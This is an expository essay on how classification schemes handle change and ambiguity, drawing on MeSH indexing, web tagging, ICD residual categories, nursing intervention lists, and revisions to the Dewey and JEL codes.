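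Scope notes are useful only if they distinguish neighbouring terms. The National Library of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for 2025 MeSH*, a list marked as in progress, has separate entries for "Prediction Algorithms", "Prediction Methods, Machine" and "Predictive Learning Models". Their notes all describe using data to predict something, so an indexer could reasonably choose any of them for the same paper. Bates points out that searchers may not have access to such notes, and those who do seldom realise they need them.

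The National Library of Medicine revises MeSH every year, and says it adds hundreds of concepts and makes thousands of changes each time. McGill Library's *What's New in MeSH* reports that the 2025 edition added "Climate Anxiety" and replaced the everyday names of some plants with Latin ones, so that peas became "Pisum sativum".

### A new heading for large language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and doctors were soon writing about what it and other large language models could do in medicine. MeSH had no heading for these models until the 2025 edition. The Czech medical library's copy of the entry, NLK's *Large Language Models*, gives this as one of the heading's places in the tree:

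- G17.035: Algorithms
- G17.035.250.500: Machine Learning
- G17.035.250.500.250: Deep Learning
- G17.035.250.500.250.500: Large Language Models

The official MeSH synonyms are less helpful than they could be. *Large Language Models*, an entry in the French health catalogue CISMeF, lists five of them, including "Language Model, Large" and "Models, Large Language", and all five only change the word order or switch between singular and plural. The abbreviation "LLM", which many people would type, is CISMeF's own addition.

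The library does not normally add new headings to old papers. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024) warns that a search for a new heading is effectively limited to papers indexed after its introduction. To find older papers, searchers can check whether the heading's entry lists the terms that indexers used before. If it doesn't, the bulletin advises trying the next broader heading, which for large language models is "Deep Learning". That search also covers the new heading, but it brings in many papers on other uses of deep learning, such as reading X-rays. An analyst who counted papers by the new heading alone might conclude that medical research on large language models began in 2025.

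The library makes exceptions for some labels for publication types. In the 2025 revision it decided to add "Scoping Review" to suitable papers going back to 2020, and it made a similar exception for "Systematic Review" in 2019.

Bates suggests a way to handle changes with less work. An editor could link the new term to the old one in a central vocabulary instead of correcting 10,000 records, and a search for either term would find both sets of papers. This works when only the name has changed, but it can't separate the older papers on language models from everything else under "Deep Learning", because nobody recorded the distinction at the time.

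### How consistently indexers apply the headings

An approved list fixes the word for each concept, but indexers still have to decide what a paper is about. Funk and Reid (1983) studied 760 articles that the library had indexed twice. For each article, they divided the number of terms both indexers chose by the number at least one chose. The average for main headings was 48%. Two indexers who chose ten headings each would get about this score if they shared six or seven.

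Agreement was higher, at 61%, for headings that represented an article's central subject. It fell to 34% when the indexers had to match on both a heading and its qualifier. Agreement was highest, at 75%, for check tags, which record routine features such as species and sex. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries*, a later study of indexing software, also cites check tags as the most consistent group.

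These percentages show that trained staff with a shared vocabulary and detailed rules still made different choices about half the time. Most of the disagreement concerned minor topics and fine distinctions, so searching for an article's main subject was more reliable than searching for a topic it discussed in passing. The percentages are not comparable with the Bell results, because each indexer chose several terms and the Bell researchers counted only a person's first word.

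Searchers are inconsistent too. Bates describes a 1988 study in which pairs of experienced searchers worked on the same question. Their search terms were identical in 1.5% of 800 comparisons and overlapped by 25% or less in more than half of them.

### What automated indexing changed

MEDLINE grew faster than the library could index it by hand. According to Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023) in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, automation began in 2002, when a program called the Medical Text Indexer started suggesting headings to human indexers. In 2021 the library announced that an improved version would do all the indexing by mid-2022.

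*Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of records that the program had indexed in February and March 2023. By librarians' standards, the program's headings represented the main concepts of the paper in only 53% of them. Sometimes it chose a heading that was too general, and sometimes it left out an important subject. The sample covers only one version of the program, and later versions may be better. It also does not show how human indexers would have done on the same papers.

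Developers usually test an indexing program by comparing its headings with those that a human chose. If two humans share only half of their headings, the program can lose marks for choices that a second human would have made, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

Automation also changes the pattern of errors. A fixed program gives the same paper the same headings every time, even when they are wrong. If it misreads an abbreviation, it may do so in every paper where the abbreviation occurs, whereas human mistakes are more scattered. But engineers who find a systematic error can correct the program and run it again. Software could also make it practical to add new headings to old papers, as physicists have done with PhySH, but at the end of 2024 the library still did not normally do this.

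### What happens when users choose their own tags

A folksonomy is the set of labels created when users tag items freely. Golder and Huberman, in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, studied Delicious, a website where people saved links to web pages and tagged them however they liked. In June 2005 they collected the complete history of 212 popular pages, which people had bookmarked 19,422 times in total.

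After about the first 100 bookmarks, each tag usually made up a nearly constant share of all the tags on a page, even though users had no approved list and their number kept growing.

Golder and Huberman explain this with a model that the mathematicians Eggenberger and Pólya devised in 1923. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. Early draws change the share of red balls a lot, but later draws change it less because the urn is fuller, so the share settles down. A new urn started the same way will probably settle at a different share.

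In this model, the balls are tags and the extra ball represents imitation. Delicious showed users the most popular tags for a page, which they could then select. A stable set of tags produced by imitation alone might reflect little more than who had arrived first. But the shares of rarer tags, which the site did not show, were also stable, so Golder and Huberman suggest that users also made similar choices because they had similar backgrounds. *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (2009) tested this with an experiment and found that a few tags came to dominate whether or not users saw suggestions.

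People can disagree a lot about how to tag a page even when each tag's share is stable. Suppose the tags on a page settle at 40% "programming", 20% "javascript" and 10% for each of four others. The probability that two randomly chosen tags match is 0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.24, which is not much better than the cooks' rate of agreement on their recipes. The popular tags may describe the page well as a group, but a person who searches for just one of them will still miss pages.

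Synonyms cause much of this trouble. Some users type "tv" and others "television", and a simple system treats "cat" and "cats" as unrelated. People also prefer different levels of detail. In experiments that Golder and Huberman cite, dog experts labeled a picture "beagle" where other people labeled it "dog". The tag "programming" may be too vague for a specialist, and "perl" may be too narrow for a beginner.

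Other tags, such as "toread" and "mystuff", are useful mainly to the person who wrote them. New tags are also hard to apply to old items. One Delicious user who started using a new tag after about 2,500 bookmarks would have had to look through all of them again to apply it consistently. The National Library of Medicine has the same problem with new headings, on a much larger scale.

The main advantage of free tags is speed. When web developers began using "ajax" for a set of technologies that had no common name, Delicious users adopted the tag without having to wait for an annual revision of approved terms.

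### Editors and users together: the LessWrong tags

LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, combines free tagging with editorial control. The Alignment Forum, a related site for research on AI alignment, displays the same tag pages. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, anyone can create a tag, apply it to any post and vote on how relevant it is. Votes from users with more karma, the site's measure of reputation, can count for more. A post keeps a tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero. If two people whose votes count for one each have applied a tag, someone whose vote counts for two can remove it by voting against it.

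The site's staff review all new tags and can delete them, merge duplicates or overrule a vote. They suggest that a new tag should have at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. This threshold is much lower than the dozens of papers a year that PhySH requires, and it suits a young subject with a small literature. The staff also advise against tags that are too broad, such as "reductionistic models", which would apply to hundreds of posts.

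LessWrong's naming rules address the same problems as MeSH's but sometimes resolve them in the opposite way. LessWrong prefers "Emotions" to the more technical "Affect" because more people will search for it, whereas MeSH replaced "peas" with a Latin name. People who write tag descriptions are supposed to include other likely search terms, which work like MeSH's entry terms, and to link to related and broader tags. When a word is vague, a note in brackets shows which meaning is intended, as in "Relationships (Interpersonal)" and "Relationships (Romantic)".

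Descriptions serve as scope notes and have the same weakness. Many people apply a tag without reading its description, and its use can drift from the intended meaning. The staff therefore want tag names to be as explicit as possible. This is difficult for the site's six core tags, which include "Rationality", "AI" and "World Modeling". The FAQ describes "World Modeling" as a catch-all for subjects that the other core tags do not cover. It is therefore partly a residual category, but a newcomer could not tell this from the name.

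LessWrong's staff want most tags to work as reading lists, and they tell users to leave out posts that barely touch on a topic or are of poor quality. They may also reject tags for heated political subjects. This selectivity helps readers who want a good introduction, but it makes the tags unreliable for measuring how much people have written about a topic. The EA Wiki, which serves a forum on effective altruism, has a rule that is easier to apply consistently. A post should get a tag if the topic is the main focus of at least one paragraph or five sentences, including in the comments.

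## Disease and nursing: what goes into "other" and what is never counted

A statistical office has to count every death under some cause, unlike a website, which can leave an essay untagged. It uses the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list that the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Bowker and Star studied the ICD and a newer list of nursing tasks for *Sorting Things Out*. Vague or unusual deaths go into the ICD's residual categories, where analysts easily lose sight of them. Much of what nurses did had no category, not even "other".

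### Why a complete list needs residual categories

A doctor writes the causes of death on a certificate, and a coder or a computer program turns the words into ICD codes. The totals have to add up to the number of people who died, so a table of deaths needs an "other" line for deaths that no other line covers. PhySH can do without "other" classes because authors may choose a broader concept instead.

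The list also has to be short enough to use. Statisticians wanted the first ICD to have only 200 categories, because a census table had room for only about that many lines. Nobody could have listed every possibility, since people often die with several conditions at once. A 1927 manual on such cases had about 8,300 terms, which form about 34 million pairs. Bowker and Star report that a complete guide to filling in a death certificate would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

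WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* separates two kinds of residual category. Coders use "unspecified" when the record lacks the detail they need. For example, if a doctor writes only "duodenal ulcer", the code is "Duodenal ulcer, unspecified". They use "other" when the record is precise but the list has no class for what it describes. Many "unspecified" codes suggest that doctors should keep better records, and many "other" codes that the list needs a new class.

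### How cases end up there

Often the doctor doesn't know the details or doesn't pass them on. In Berlin at the turn of the twentieth century, doctors were reluctant to share information about their patients' illnesses. One table listed 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis, and 12,844 (88% of the total) of bronchitis with no further description.

Haste has a similar effect. Many doctors find death certificates boring and would rather spend the time on living patients, so they are tempted to write a vague cause. Studies of certificates also find that doctors favour certain categories, which vary by region. Rare conditions go into "other" because a separate line for each would be almost empty every year.

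Bowker and Star think some vagueness in the ICD was necessary, because doctors, statisticians and epidemiologists would not have agreed on precise definitions. At the ICD's first revision, the American representatives wanted to drop "children's convulsions", which describes a symptom more than a disease. The committee kept it because otherwise more deaths would have counted as "unknown causes" and the public might have stopped trusting the statistics.

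Stigma can lead doctors to misclassify a death. A doctor who wants to spare a family's feelings may write "heart failure" instead of syphilis, or "stroke" instead of suicide. Some countries avoid this by having doctors fill in two forms, a public one for the funeral director and an anonymous one for the statisticians. Where there is only a public form, the false cause goes into the statistics, and people can't detect the error from a growing "other" category.

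### How the statistics hide the residue

The designers of the ICD deliberately scattered its residual categories. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the list but never as a top-level heading, so that the uncertainty does not all fall on one disease or part of the body. The statistician Jacques Bertillon estimated that, together, these categories contained over half of all deaths in Paris in 1900, though readers of the published tables would not have known this.

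Coding rules can also make vague records look precise. Before the ICD's eighth revision, coders assumed that an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause was due to syphilis. WHO warns that such assumptions change between revisions, so an apparent fall in a disease may only reflect a change in the coding rules.

Overdose deaths in the United States are a well-documented example of both kinds of residual category. Coders use the ICD-10 code T50.9 when a death certificate does not identify the drug, and the official count of opioid deaths leaves these people out even if they took opioids. Andrew Boslett and colleagues, in *Using contributing causes of death improves prediction of opioid involvement* (2020), estimated how many of them had taken opioids. They used deaths with known drugs to find which personal characteristics and other conditions on the certificate predicted opioid use.

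| Overdose deaths in the United States, 1999–2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 632,331 |
| Drug identified | 494,316 |
| Drug not identified | 138,015 |
| Drug not identified, but probably an opioid | 99,160 |

Adding the last group would raise the number of opioid deaths by about 28%. The correction varied widely by state, and Scientific American reported that it more than doubled the count in Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. A ranking of states by their official figures would therefore partly reflect how well officials filled in death certificates.

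The estimate assumes that deaths with and without an identified drug are alike once the model has adjusted for the other information. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* left unidentified drugs out of its main opioid count and reported no evidence that most were opioids. But *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, an earlier statistical adjustment, also found that death certificates substantially understated the role of opioid painkillers. The undercount is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

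Death certificates have since become more specific. Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026), in *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, found that the share of overdose records listing a specific drug or class of drugs rose from 87.7% in 2017 to 96.0% in 2023. Part of any recorded increase in deaths from a particular drug over those years could therefore come from better reporting.

Better certificates don't help if the list has no class for the drug. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, has no ICD-10 code of its own. Coders put it under T40.4, a residual category called "other synthetic narcotics", with tramadol and several other drugs. In 2023 fentanyl appeared on the certificates for 73,297 of 106,352 overdose deaths (69%), more than any other drug.

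Garnett and colleagues got the fentanyl figure by searching the doctors' original wording, with a program that recognises brand names, street names and misspellings such as "cocaien". They could do this only because someone had kept the words as well as the codes. Such a search can take a drug out of "other" only if someone wrote the drug down.

Health statisticians call vague or incorrect cause-of-death codes "garbage codes". Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) warn in *Public health utility of cause of death data* that these codes mask the true distribution of causes of death. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, has its own methods for handling them.

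### Star's account of how things become residual

Cases in a residual category can have little in common. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists ten labels for such categories, including "refused to answer", "not stated" and "incoherent". When an official marks an answer as incoherent, the person who gave it may have dementia, speak another language or just be tired of surveys.

Star takes many of her examples from the early years of AIDS. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer previously found mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger men in San Francisco. Many of them were gay, and one early name for AIDS was "gay-related immune deficiency". Stigma made it harder for medical researchers to learn about these men's lives. The name also didn't fit the health workers and blood transfusion recipients who had the disease, and their cases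 were left over and unexplained for several years.

Other things become residual because they are rare. When Star wrote, the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs too uncommon to count separately. She points out that prime minister would be one of these jobs. A similar rule for diseases would hide a few cases of bubonic plague, which a health department would want to know about.

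Rare events can also look like mistakes. A squiggle on a seismometer might come from an earthquake, a nuclear test or an equipment fault, and technicians often treat odd signals as faults. Star observes that such signals become a subject of study only when they accumulate and someone notices them systematically.

Some people who don't fit a classification never appear in its residual category. Credit card companies use purchases to predict whether customers will repay their debts, and Star had heard that buying a skull-shaped gear knob counted against people. A careful driver who buys one gets the same low rating as a reckless driver. She calls this a "shadow residual", because the record looks complete but omits why the person doesn't fit. Star also knew a homeless man in San Diego who sold his HIV drugs to buy food but appeared in the health statistics as a patient receiving treatment.

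Information can also be lost between forms. After a skiing accident, the ski patrol, the helicopter medics and the hospital staff each fill in their own forms. They may also know things about the patient that don't fit on any of them. Ellen Balka, a health researcher whose work Star describes, calls this unofficial knowledge a "shadow chart".

Star argues that a case is residual only in relation to the questions someone is asking, so statistics alone cannot explain why it is residual. She suggests that researchers begin with the experience of people who were classified as residual. Bowker and Star similarly advise designers to watch who decides what counts as "other", because examining the leftover cases shows how a scheme is organised. They also suggest that residual categories grow too large when a scheme ignores that people and things can belong to several groups at once.

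The advice is sound, but the size of a residual category is a poor guide to its importance. Berlin's huge count of unspecified bronchitis did not mean that doctors had missed a disease, whereas the first cases of AIDS, a new disease, were few. The ICD also spreads its residual cases across many small classes, which makes them harder to monitor because someone has to add up the classes to see the total.

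### Listing what nurses do

In *Enacting silence* (2007), Star and Bowker define residual categories more broadly, as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. An example is invisible work, which people need but which goes unrecorded because no category exists for it.

Hospitals used to keep very little record of nursing. Some removed the nurses' notes after a patient went home, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the legal time limit had passed, according to a 1990 medical records textbook quoted in *Classifying Nursing Work* by Bowker, Star and Spasser. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. When nurses did physical therapists' work at weekends, the payment could go to the therapy department or to the hospital in general.

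Nurses contributed to the problem too. Many disliked paperwork because it took time away from patients, and few wrote the care plans that hospitals needed for accreditation.

Researchers in Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC). They listed what nurses do and revised the list using surveys, focus groups and a large network of nurses. The original version had 336 interventions in 26 classes and six domains. Each intervention had a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement", for example, covered ways to help a patient breathe. With a shared list, a hospital could record this work, calculate its cost and study whether it helped.

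Deciding what to include was partly political. The team began with direct care at the bedside because nurses saw this as real nursing. But nurses also had to check the resuscitation carts on every shift, and if the list left this out, hospitals that used the list for billing would not pay for the time. The second edition added such indirect care. The first edition also omitted leech therapy, despite research supporting it, because the team feared critics would mock it as folk medicine. The team added it once NIC had a better reputation.

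One researcher's proposal for an intervention failed because no published research supported the intervention. The researcher planned to write a paper on it and resubmit the proposal with the paper as evidence.

### Comparability, visibility and control

Bowker and Star identify three aims that the designers of NIC could not fully achieve together:

- Comparability means that a term refers to the same work in every hospital.
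- Visibility means that the list includes work that previously went unrecorded.
- Control means that nurses can still use their own judgement about how to do the work.

Comparing nursing across hospitals requires a standard vocabulary, but a ward may need its own terms to describe its work properly. In trials, nurses in different specialties routinely used between 20% and 80% of NIC's terms. A hospital for the elderly, for example, has no use for "Newborn Care". The team required hospitals to keep the standard names and definitions but let them make modest changes to the activities under each one.

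Visibility conflicts with control when the list becomes too detailed. Some experienced nurses found it insulting to be told to shake down a thermometer after taking a temperature. Humour was even harder to describe. NIC lists it as an intervention with fifteen activities, including finding out what kinds of humour the patient likes. It is hard to say when a joke becomes a treatment, or what a hospital should charge for it, though few people would deny that humour helps.

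Cost comparisons threaten nurses' control over their work most directly. Once administrators can see how long each task takes, they can assign tasks that seem to need little skill to lower-paid staff. They can also monitor individual nurses more closely. Ina Wagner, who studied computerised nursing records in France and Austria, thought nurses might gain recognition but then have to fit their work to the categories their employers could bill for.

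In a 1995 open letter, William Cody accused NIC's designers of adopting the language of a single school of thought and excluding earlier nursing theorists. The Iowa team replied that nursing had moved beyond those theorists' models. Nurses at one test site complained that the new vocabulary and computer system made them feel like novices again.

Bowker and Star accept much of the case against full visibility. They write that visibility "is not an unmitigated good" and approve of the NIC team's decision to leave some things vague. NIC names each intervention but leaves room for judgement in how to carry it out. Bowker and Star also want designers to keep a record of who argued for which categories, so that people can reopen those decisions later.

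But vagueness is risky, because a hospital that is cutting costs may cut work whose value it has no record of, as well as work it can see. Nurses therefore had good reason to want a list, even an imperfect one. However, if administrators believe that a list is complete, they are even less likely to notice what it leaves out. Bowker and colleagues add that omissions are hard to prove, because the evidence would have to come from records, which contain only what the scheme has categories for.

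### Research work without a topic

Bowker and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot evaluate or reward work that its information systems do not represent. They had government, industry and medicine in mind. Applying the argument to research is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from how topic schemes work.

A topic scheme records what a paper is about. A paper that repeats an earlier experiment to check the result is usually about the same subject as the original, so both get the same topic terms. An analyst would count two papers without knowing that one was a replication. The same problem affects negative results, because a trial that finds a drug useless belongs under the same drug and disease as a trial that finds it effective.

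The designers of a scheme could fix this by adding a facet for the kind of work. Medical indexers already do something similar with publication-type labels such as "Systematic Review", which they can add to a paper on any disease. A label for replications or negative results would work the same way, but it would miss any that researchers never published.

Software maintenance and peer review are harder to include because they often produce no paper. A programmer might spend ten years maintaining a program that hundreds of researchers use, while the only paper about it describes the first version. A reviewer's report may go only to the editor and the author. No classification of papers can represent this work, however good its categories are. Universities and funders would have to collect separate records of it, and they would face the same choices as the Iowa team. Counting completed reviews,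 for example, would give reviewers some credit but could also encourage them to write more reviews and spend less time on each.

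## Library and economics codes: what it costs to revise a scheme

Adding a missing class to a scheme can often be done without disturbing the rest. Moving or splitting an existing class is harder, because people have already labelled things with it. Thousands of books may have the old number on their spines, or an analyst may have decades of statistics that depend on it. This can lead to lock-in, where users keep a scheme because changing it would be more trouble than living with its faults.

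Two widely used schemes had to change anyway: the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many librarians use to arrange books, and the Journal of Economic Literature (JEL) codes, which economists use to label papers.

### Dewey's promise to keep the numbers

Melvil Dewey published his decimal classification in 1876. Libraries had been numbering books by their position on the shelves, and he numbered them by subject instead. According to the Library of Congress, the first edition had 926 classes on 44 pages, while the 1989 edition had 3,344 pages. *The Dewey Decimal Classification* (Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz, 2009) reports that libraries in 138 countries use the scheme.

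Most of this growth was easy because the numbers can be extended like decimals. When acid rain became a subject, the editors added a 6 to 363.738, the number for pollution, and no older book had to move.

After Dewey changed what some numbers meant in an early edition, he promised not to do so again unless it was absolutely critical. Librarians call this policy the integrity of numbers. The University of Copenhagen's *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* criticises it for putting administrative convenience ahead of scholarship.

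*Universe of Subjects and DDC Engineering* (Dhyani, 1987) describes how later editors wavered. They kept the promise of stable numbers until the fourteenth edition, but in the fifteenth they moved more than a thousand subjects to keep pace with knowledge. In the sixteenth, they renewed the commitment to stable numbers but made another 1,600 relocations. The count fell to 800, 400 and 340 in the next three editions, but some subjects moved repeatedly. Ecological communities, for example, moved from 574.55 in the seventeenth edition to 574.524 in the eighteenth and 574.5247 in the nineteenth.

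When a class had too many faults to repair, the editors discarded its entire list of numbers and wrote a new one, which librarians call a phoenix schedule. A 1985 draft for biology divided the subject first by biological process and then by organism, reversing the order used in earlier editions. Dhyani complained that the editors had kept adding numbers to the biology class after announcing that they would replace it. A library that adopted every change would have to relabel the same books twice. Most Indian libraries avoided the problem by staying with the sixteenth edition, from 1958.

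### Computing moves to 004–006

By the 1980s computing had outgrown its place in the scheme. Mary Powers, who worked in a library's cataloguing department, traced the changes in a talk to cyberneticists, *The rise and fall of Cybernetics* (Powers, 1984). The earliest mention she found of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was a note under 006 in the 1958 edition. In 1965 the editors moved it to 001.5, "Communication", and made artificial intelligence one of its subdivisions. By 1979 they had renamed all of 001.5 "Cybernetics and Related Disciplines".

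Computer science had the neighbouring number 001.6, where books on machines, programming and applications were mixed together. The editors addressed this in a separate volume, *DDC, Dewey decimal classification 004-006 data processing and computer science* (Beall, Comaromi and colleagues, 1985). It put computer science at 004, programming at 005, and special hardware and applications at 006. It also made cybernetics a subdivision of systems theory at 003 and put artificial intelligence at 006.

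These numbers had been empty or nearly empty, so a library could leave its older books at 001.6 without mixing them up with books on another subject. Such mixing is a risk when a phoenix schedule gives new meanings to numbers already in use.

Powers gave two reasons why cybernetics had lost its place. The fields it once brought together had grown into separate specialties, and cyberneticists had concentrated on communication and neglected control theory. She thought systems theory would not have absorbed cybernetics if they had given control theory more attention. Artificial intelligence is now at 006.3, within "Special computer methods", near pattern recognition and computer graphics, because Dewey divides knowledge first by discipline and its editors treat artificial intelligence as a branch of computing.

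Books about the uses of artificial intelligence are shelved with the subject they serve, under a rule for computer applications from OCLC (2013), the library cooperative that maintains Dewey. For a book on artificial intelligence in banking, a cataloguer starts with 332.1 for banking, adds 0285 for computer applications and then 63 for artificial intelligence, which gives 332.1028563. A reader who wants everything on artificial intelligence therefore has to look on many shelves.

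The number 006.3 is still under discussion. OCLC has expanded the name to "Artificial intelligence and natural computing", and its editorial committee sent back a proposed revision because members wanted more for such a popular topic. The Library of Congress's own scheme still listed artificial intelligence under cybernetics in 2008.

### What it costs to relabel a library

A library that adopts a relocation has to choose a new number for each book, correct the catalogue, relabel the book and move it to another shelf. If one old number becomes one new number, a computer can do the first two steps. But 001.6 was split into many numbers, so somebody had to decide what each book was about.

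Published costs come from libraries that changed their whole scheme. *Firestone phasing out a uniquely Princeton way to classify books* (Bernstein) gives the projected cost of the change at Princeton University's main library. *The Practical Economics and accomplishments of the reclassification project* (Luswili, 2010) adds up the direct costs at North Carolina Central University, including staff, equipment, supplies and OCLC's charges.

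| Library | Change of scheme | Books | Cost | Cost per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Its own scheme to Library of Congress | 750,000 | $1.6 million | $2.13 |
| North Carolina Central | Dewey to Library of Congress | 69,879 | $585,100 | $8.37 |

At these rates, a library with 5,000 computing books would have paid between about $11,000 and $42,000 to move them to 004–006. This is only a rough guide, because the two projects took place in different years and a small job may cost more per book than a large one. One relocation looks affordable, but a library that followed every edition would face such bills repeatedly. After seven years, North Carolina Central still had nearly 136,000 books to convert, which would cost another $1.1 million at the same rate.

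Reclassifying a library also takes time and space. Olafsson and Doig describe in *Reclassification of an art and design library* how the University of Dundee moved about 40,000 items from the Universal Decimal Classification to Dewey. A contractor's software found matches for only about 42% of the catalogue records, so people had to classify most of the rest by hand. About fourteen staff, most of them working on the project part-time, relabelled the books between June 2021 and February 2022. Relabelled books could not go on their new shelves until the books already there had been moved, and at times there seemed to be more books on tables and floors, including those of a café, than on the shelves.

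Many libraries put off the expense by using the new scheme only for new books. Princeton did this in the late 1960s, and for about forty years its books on American history stood in different parts of the building. The University of Kentucky adopted the Library of Congress scheme in 1978 but did not plan to convert the rest of its collection until 1992 (Lewis and Seago, 2000, *An Automated Reclassification Project at the University of Kentucky*). During a conversion, readers may need a map, such as the one in Arkansas Tech University's *Pardon Our Shelves* (2026), which shows Dewey books to the north and Library of Congress books to the south.

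Even if a library always uses Dewey, revisions to the scheme can separate books on the same subject. Tennis (2012), in *The Strange Case of Eugenics*, calls this a problem of collocative integrity, which is a scheme's ability to keep works on one subject together through successive revisions.

### Economists argue about theory

Revising the JEL codes does not require reshelving anything, because the codes label papers. Revision was still difficult because economists disagreed about their subject. In *Classifying economics*, Cherrier (2017) identifies major revisions in 1938–44, 1955–56, 1966 and 1988–90, and uses them to trace how economics changed.

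During the first of these, the US government wanted a register of scientists who could help in the war. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *A History of the JEL Codes* describes how the psychologist Carl Brigham asked the American Economic Association (AEA) for a list of economists' specialties and received several incompatible lists. Most began with theory. Some then listed resources, labour and industry, which suited an older view of economics as the study of production. Others put business cycles, public finance and money next, which suited John Maynard Keynes's followers. The association's secretary, James Washington Bell, wanted a tree like Linnaeus's classification of living things. The committee agreed that this was too complex but could not agree on anything else.

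Brigham needed a scheme that would fit on punched cards. He made one list of 200 problems that economists studied and another of goods, from poultry to explosives. For each good, an economist chose a "method of attack", such as manufacture or pricing. The second list and its methods worked like two facets. They were good for finding an expert on zinc prices, for example. The AEA had also hoped to use the scheme for its literature, but found it inadequate for that purpose.

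By 1955 the dispute was about whether theory should have its own class. Fritz Machlup wanted a class for abstract theory, and separate ones for quantitative techniques and measurements, because he thought some basic hypotheses could not be tested independently. Bernard Haley, the editor of the *American Economic Review*, wanted to keep theoretical and empirical work on a subject together. He asked Machlup, "is there any economic theory worth its salt that is not applied". Haley's arrangement won, but the word "theory" went back into the title of the leading class.

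The next revision began for practical reasons. The literature was growing, computers needed standard codes, and Richard Ruggles had found that the top classes held too many articles to be useful. But the argument about theory soon resumed. One proposal put economic forecasting under theory, and Ruggles objected that forecasters mostly did empirical work. William Baumol suggested moving forecasting to a new class for applied economics. The final scheme kept a group for general theory and put forecasting with growth and development.

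John Pencavel and two colleagues, who led the revision of 1988–90, set out to end the separation of theory from empirical work because they thought good research combined the two. Some economists objected, and others wanted a way to tell the two kinds of article apart, so the editors began to divide most subjects into "theory" and "empirical analysis". Hendrik Houthakker pointed out that this undid their original plan. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the editors then merged nearly all these pairs, and the old theory class broke up into about 40 scattered subfields.

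The American Economic Association's *JEL Classification System / EconLit Subject Descriptors* still uses the new order. It begins with general economics (A), the history of economic thought and methodology (B), and mathematical and quantitative methods (C), followed by microeconomics (D), macroeconomics (E), and then mostly fields such as trade, finance and labour. Quantitative methods have a main class, but theory does not. Applied work no longer has to go in a different class from the theory it tests. Only consumers and firms still have separate codes for theory and empirical work, such as D11 for consumer theory and D12 for empirical work on consumers.

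A main class is a way of sorting papers, so economists could value theory just as highly after distributing it among other classes. The change therefore does not show that theorists had lost prestige.

### Path dependence and the case against it

Economists use path dependence to explain why people might keep using something inferior. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as its example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining was expensive, so a small early lead could last. David argued that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster but arrived too late to displace QWERTY.

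W. Brian Arthur gave a mathematical version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model can be adapted to libraries that choose, one after another, between schemes A and B:

1. Half the libraries prefer A for its design. They value A at 10 points and B at 6. The other half have the opposite preference.
2. Each scheme gains one point for every library already using it, because those libraries can share catalogue records.
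3. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of users, a library that prefers A's design will still choose B when 6 + n_B > 10 + n_A, or n_B − n_A > 4.
4. Once B is five libraries ahead, every later library chooses B and the lead keeps growing. The same is true of A if it gets five ahead first.

If the two kinds of library arrive in random order, one scheme eventually gets all the new users, but chance decides which, so it may not be the better one. Early events also matter in the urn model of tagging, but an urn can settle at any mixture of colours.

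Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the conclusion in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was weak and came partly from tests in which its inventor had a role. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argued more generally that an early choice can last without doing any harm, or can turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time. Neither case shows that people are making a mistake now. They are making one only if an alternative is available whose benefits exceed the full cost of switching. If such an alternative exists, somebody has a reason to organise the change, perhaps for profit.

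This objection applies to lock-in as defined above. If changing a scheme would cause users more trouble than its faults do, they are right to keep it.

### How well the theory fits the two schemes

Library history has the elements of Arthur's model. Ernest Richardson, who devised Princeton's scheme, wrote in 1902 that he would have used the Library of Congress scheme if it had appeared three or four years earlier. The consequences for Princeton lasted over a century. Dundee switched to Dewey so that it could buy books already labelled and stop maintaining its own scheme.

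Despite Dewey's early lead, many large public and university libraries moved to the Library of Congress scheme during the 1960s (Rai 1994, *Reclassification in the 1990s*). The advantage of sharing should have kept them with Dewey, but it was also part of why they left, because one large producer of records could outweigh many existing users. Dougherty, writing during the change, explained that libraries mainly wanted to use the cataloguing that the Library of Congress had already done.

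Junior colleges provide a further test, because a new college has no old books to relabel. Taylor surveyed 690 of them in *Classification Trends in Junior College Libraries* and found that Dewey's share had fallen from 96.5% in 1961 to just over three-quarters. Of the 159 colleges founded since 1961, 38.2% used the Library of Congress scheme, compared with less than a quarter of all colleges surveyed. The cost of conversion therefore probably kept some older colleges from switching. But most new colleges didn't choose the Library of Congress scheme, so that cost can't fully explain Dewey's survival.

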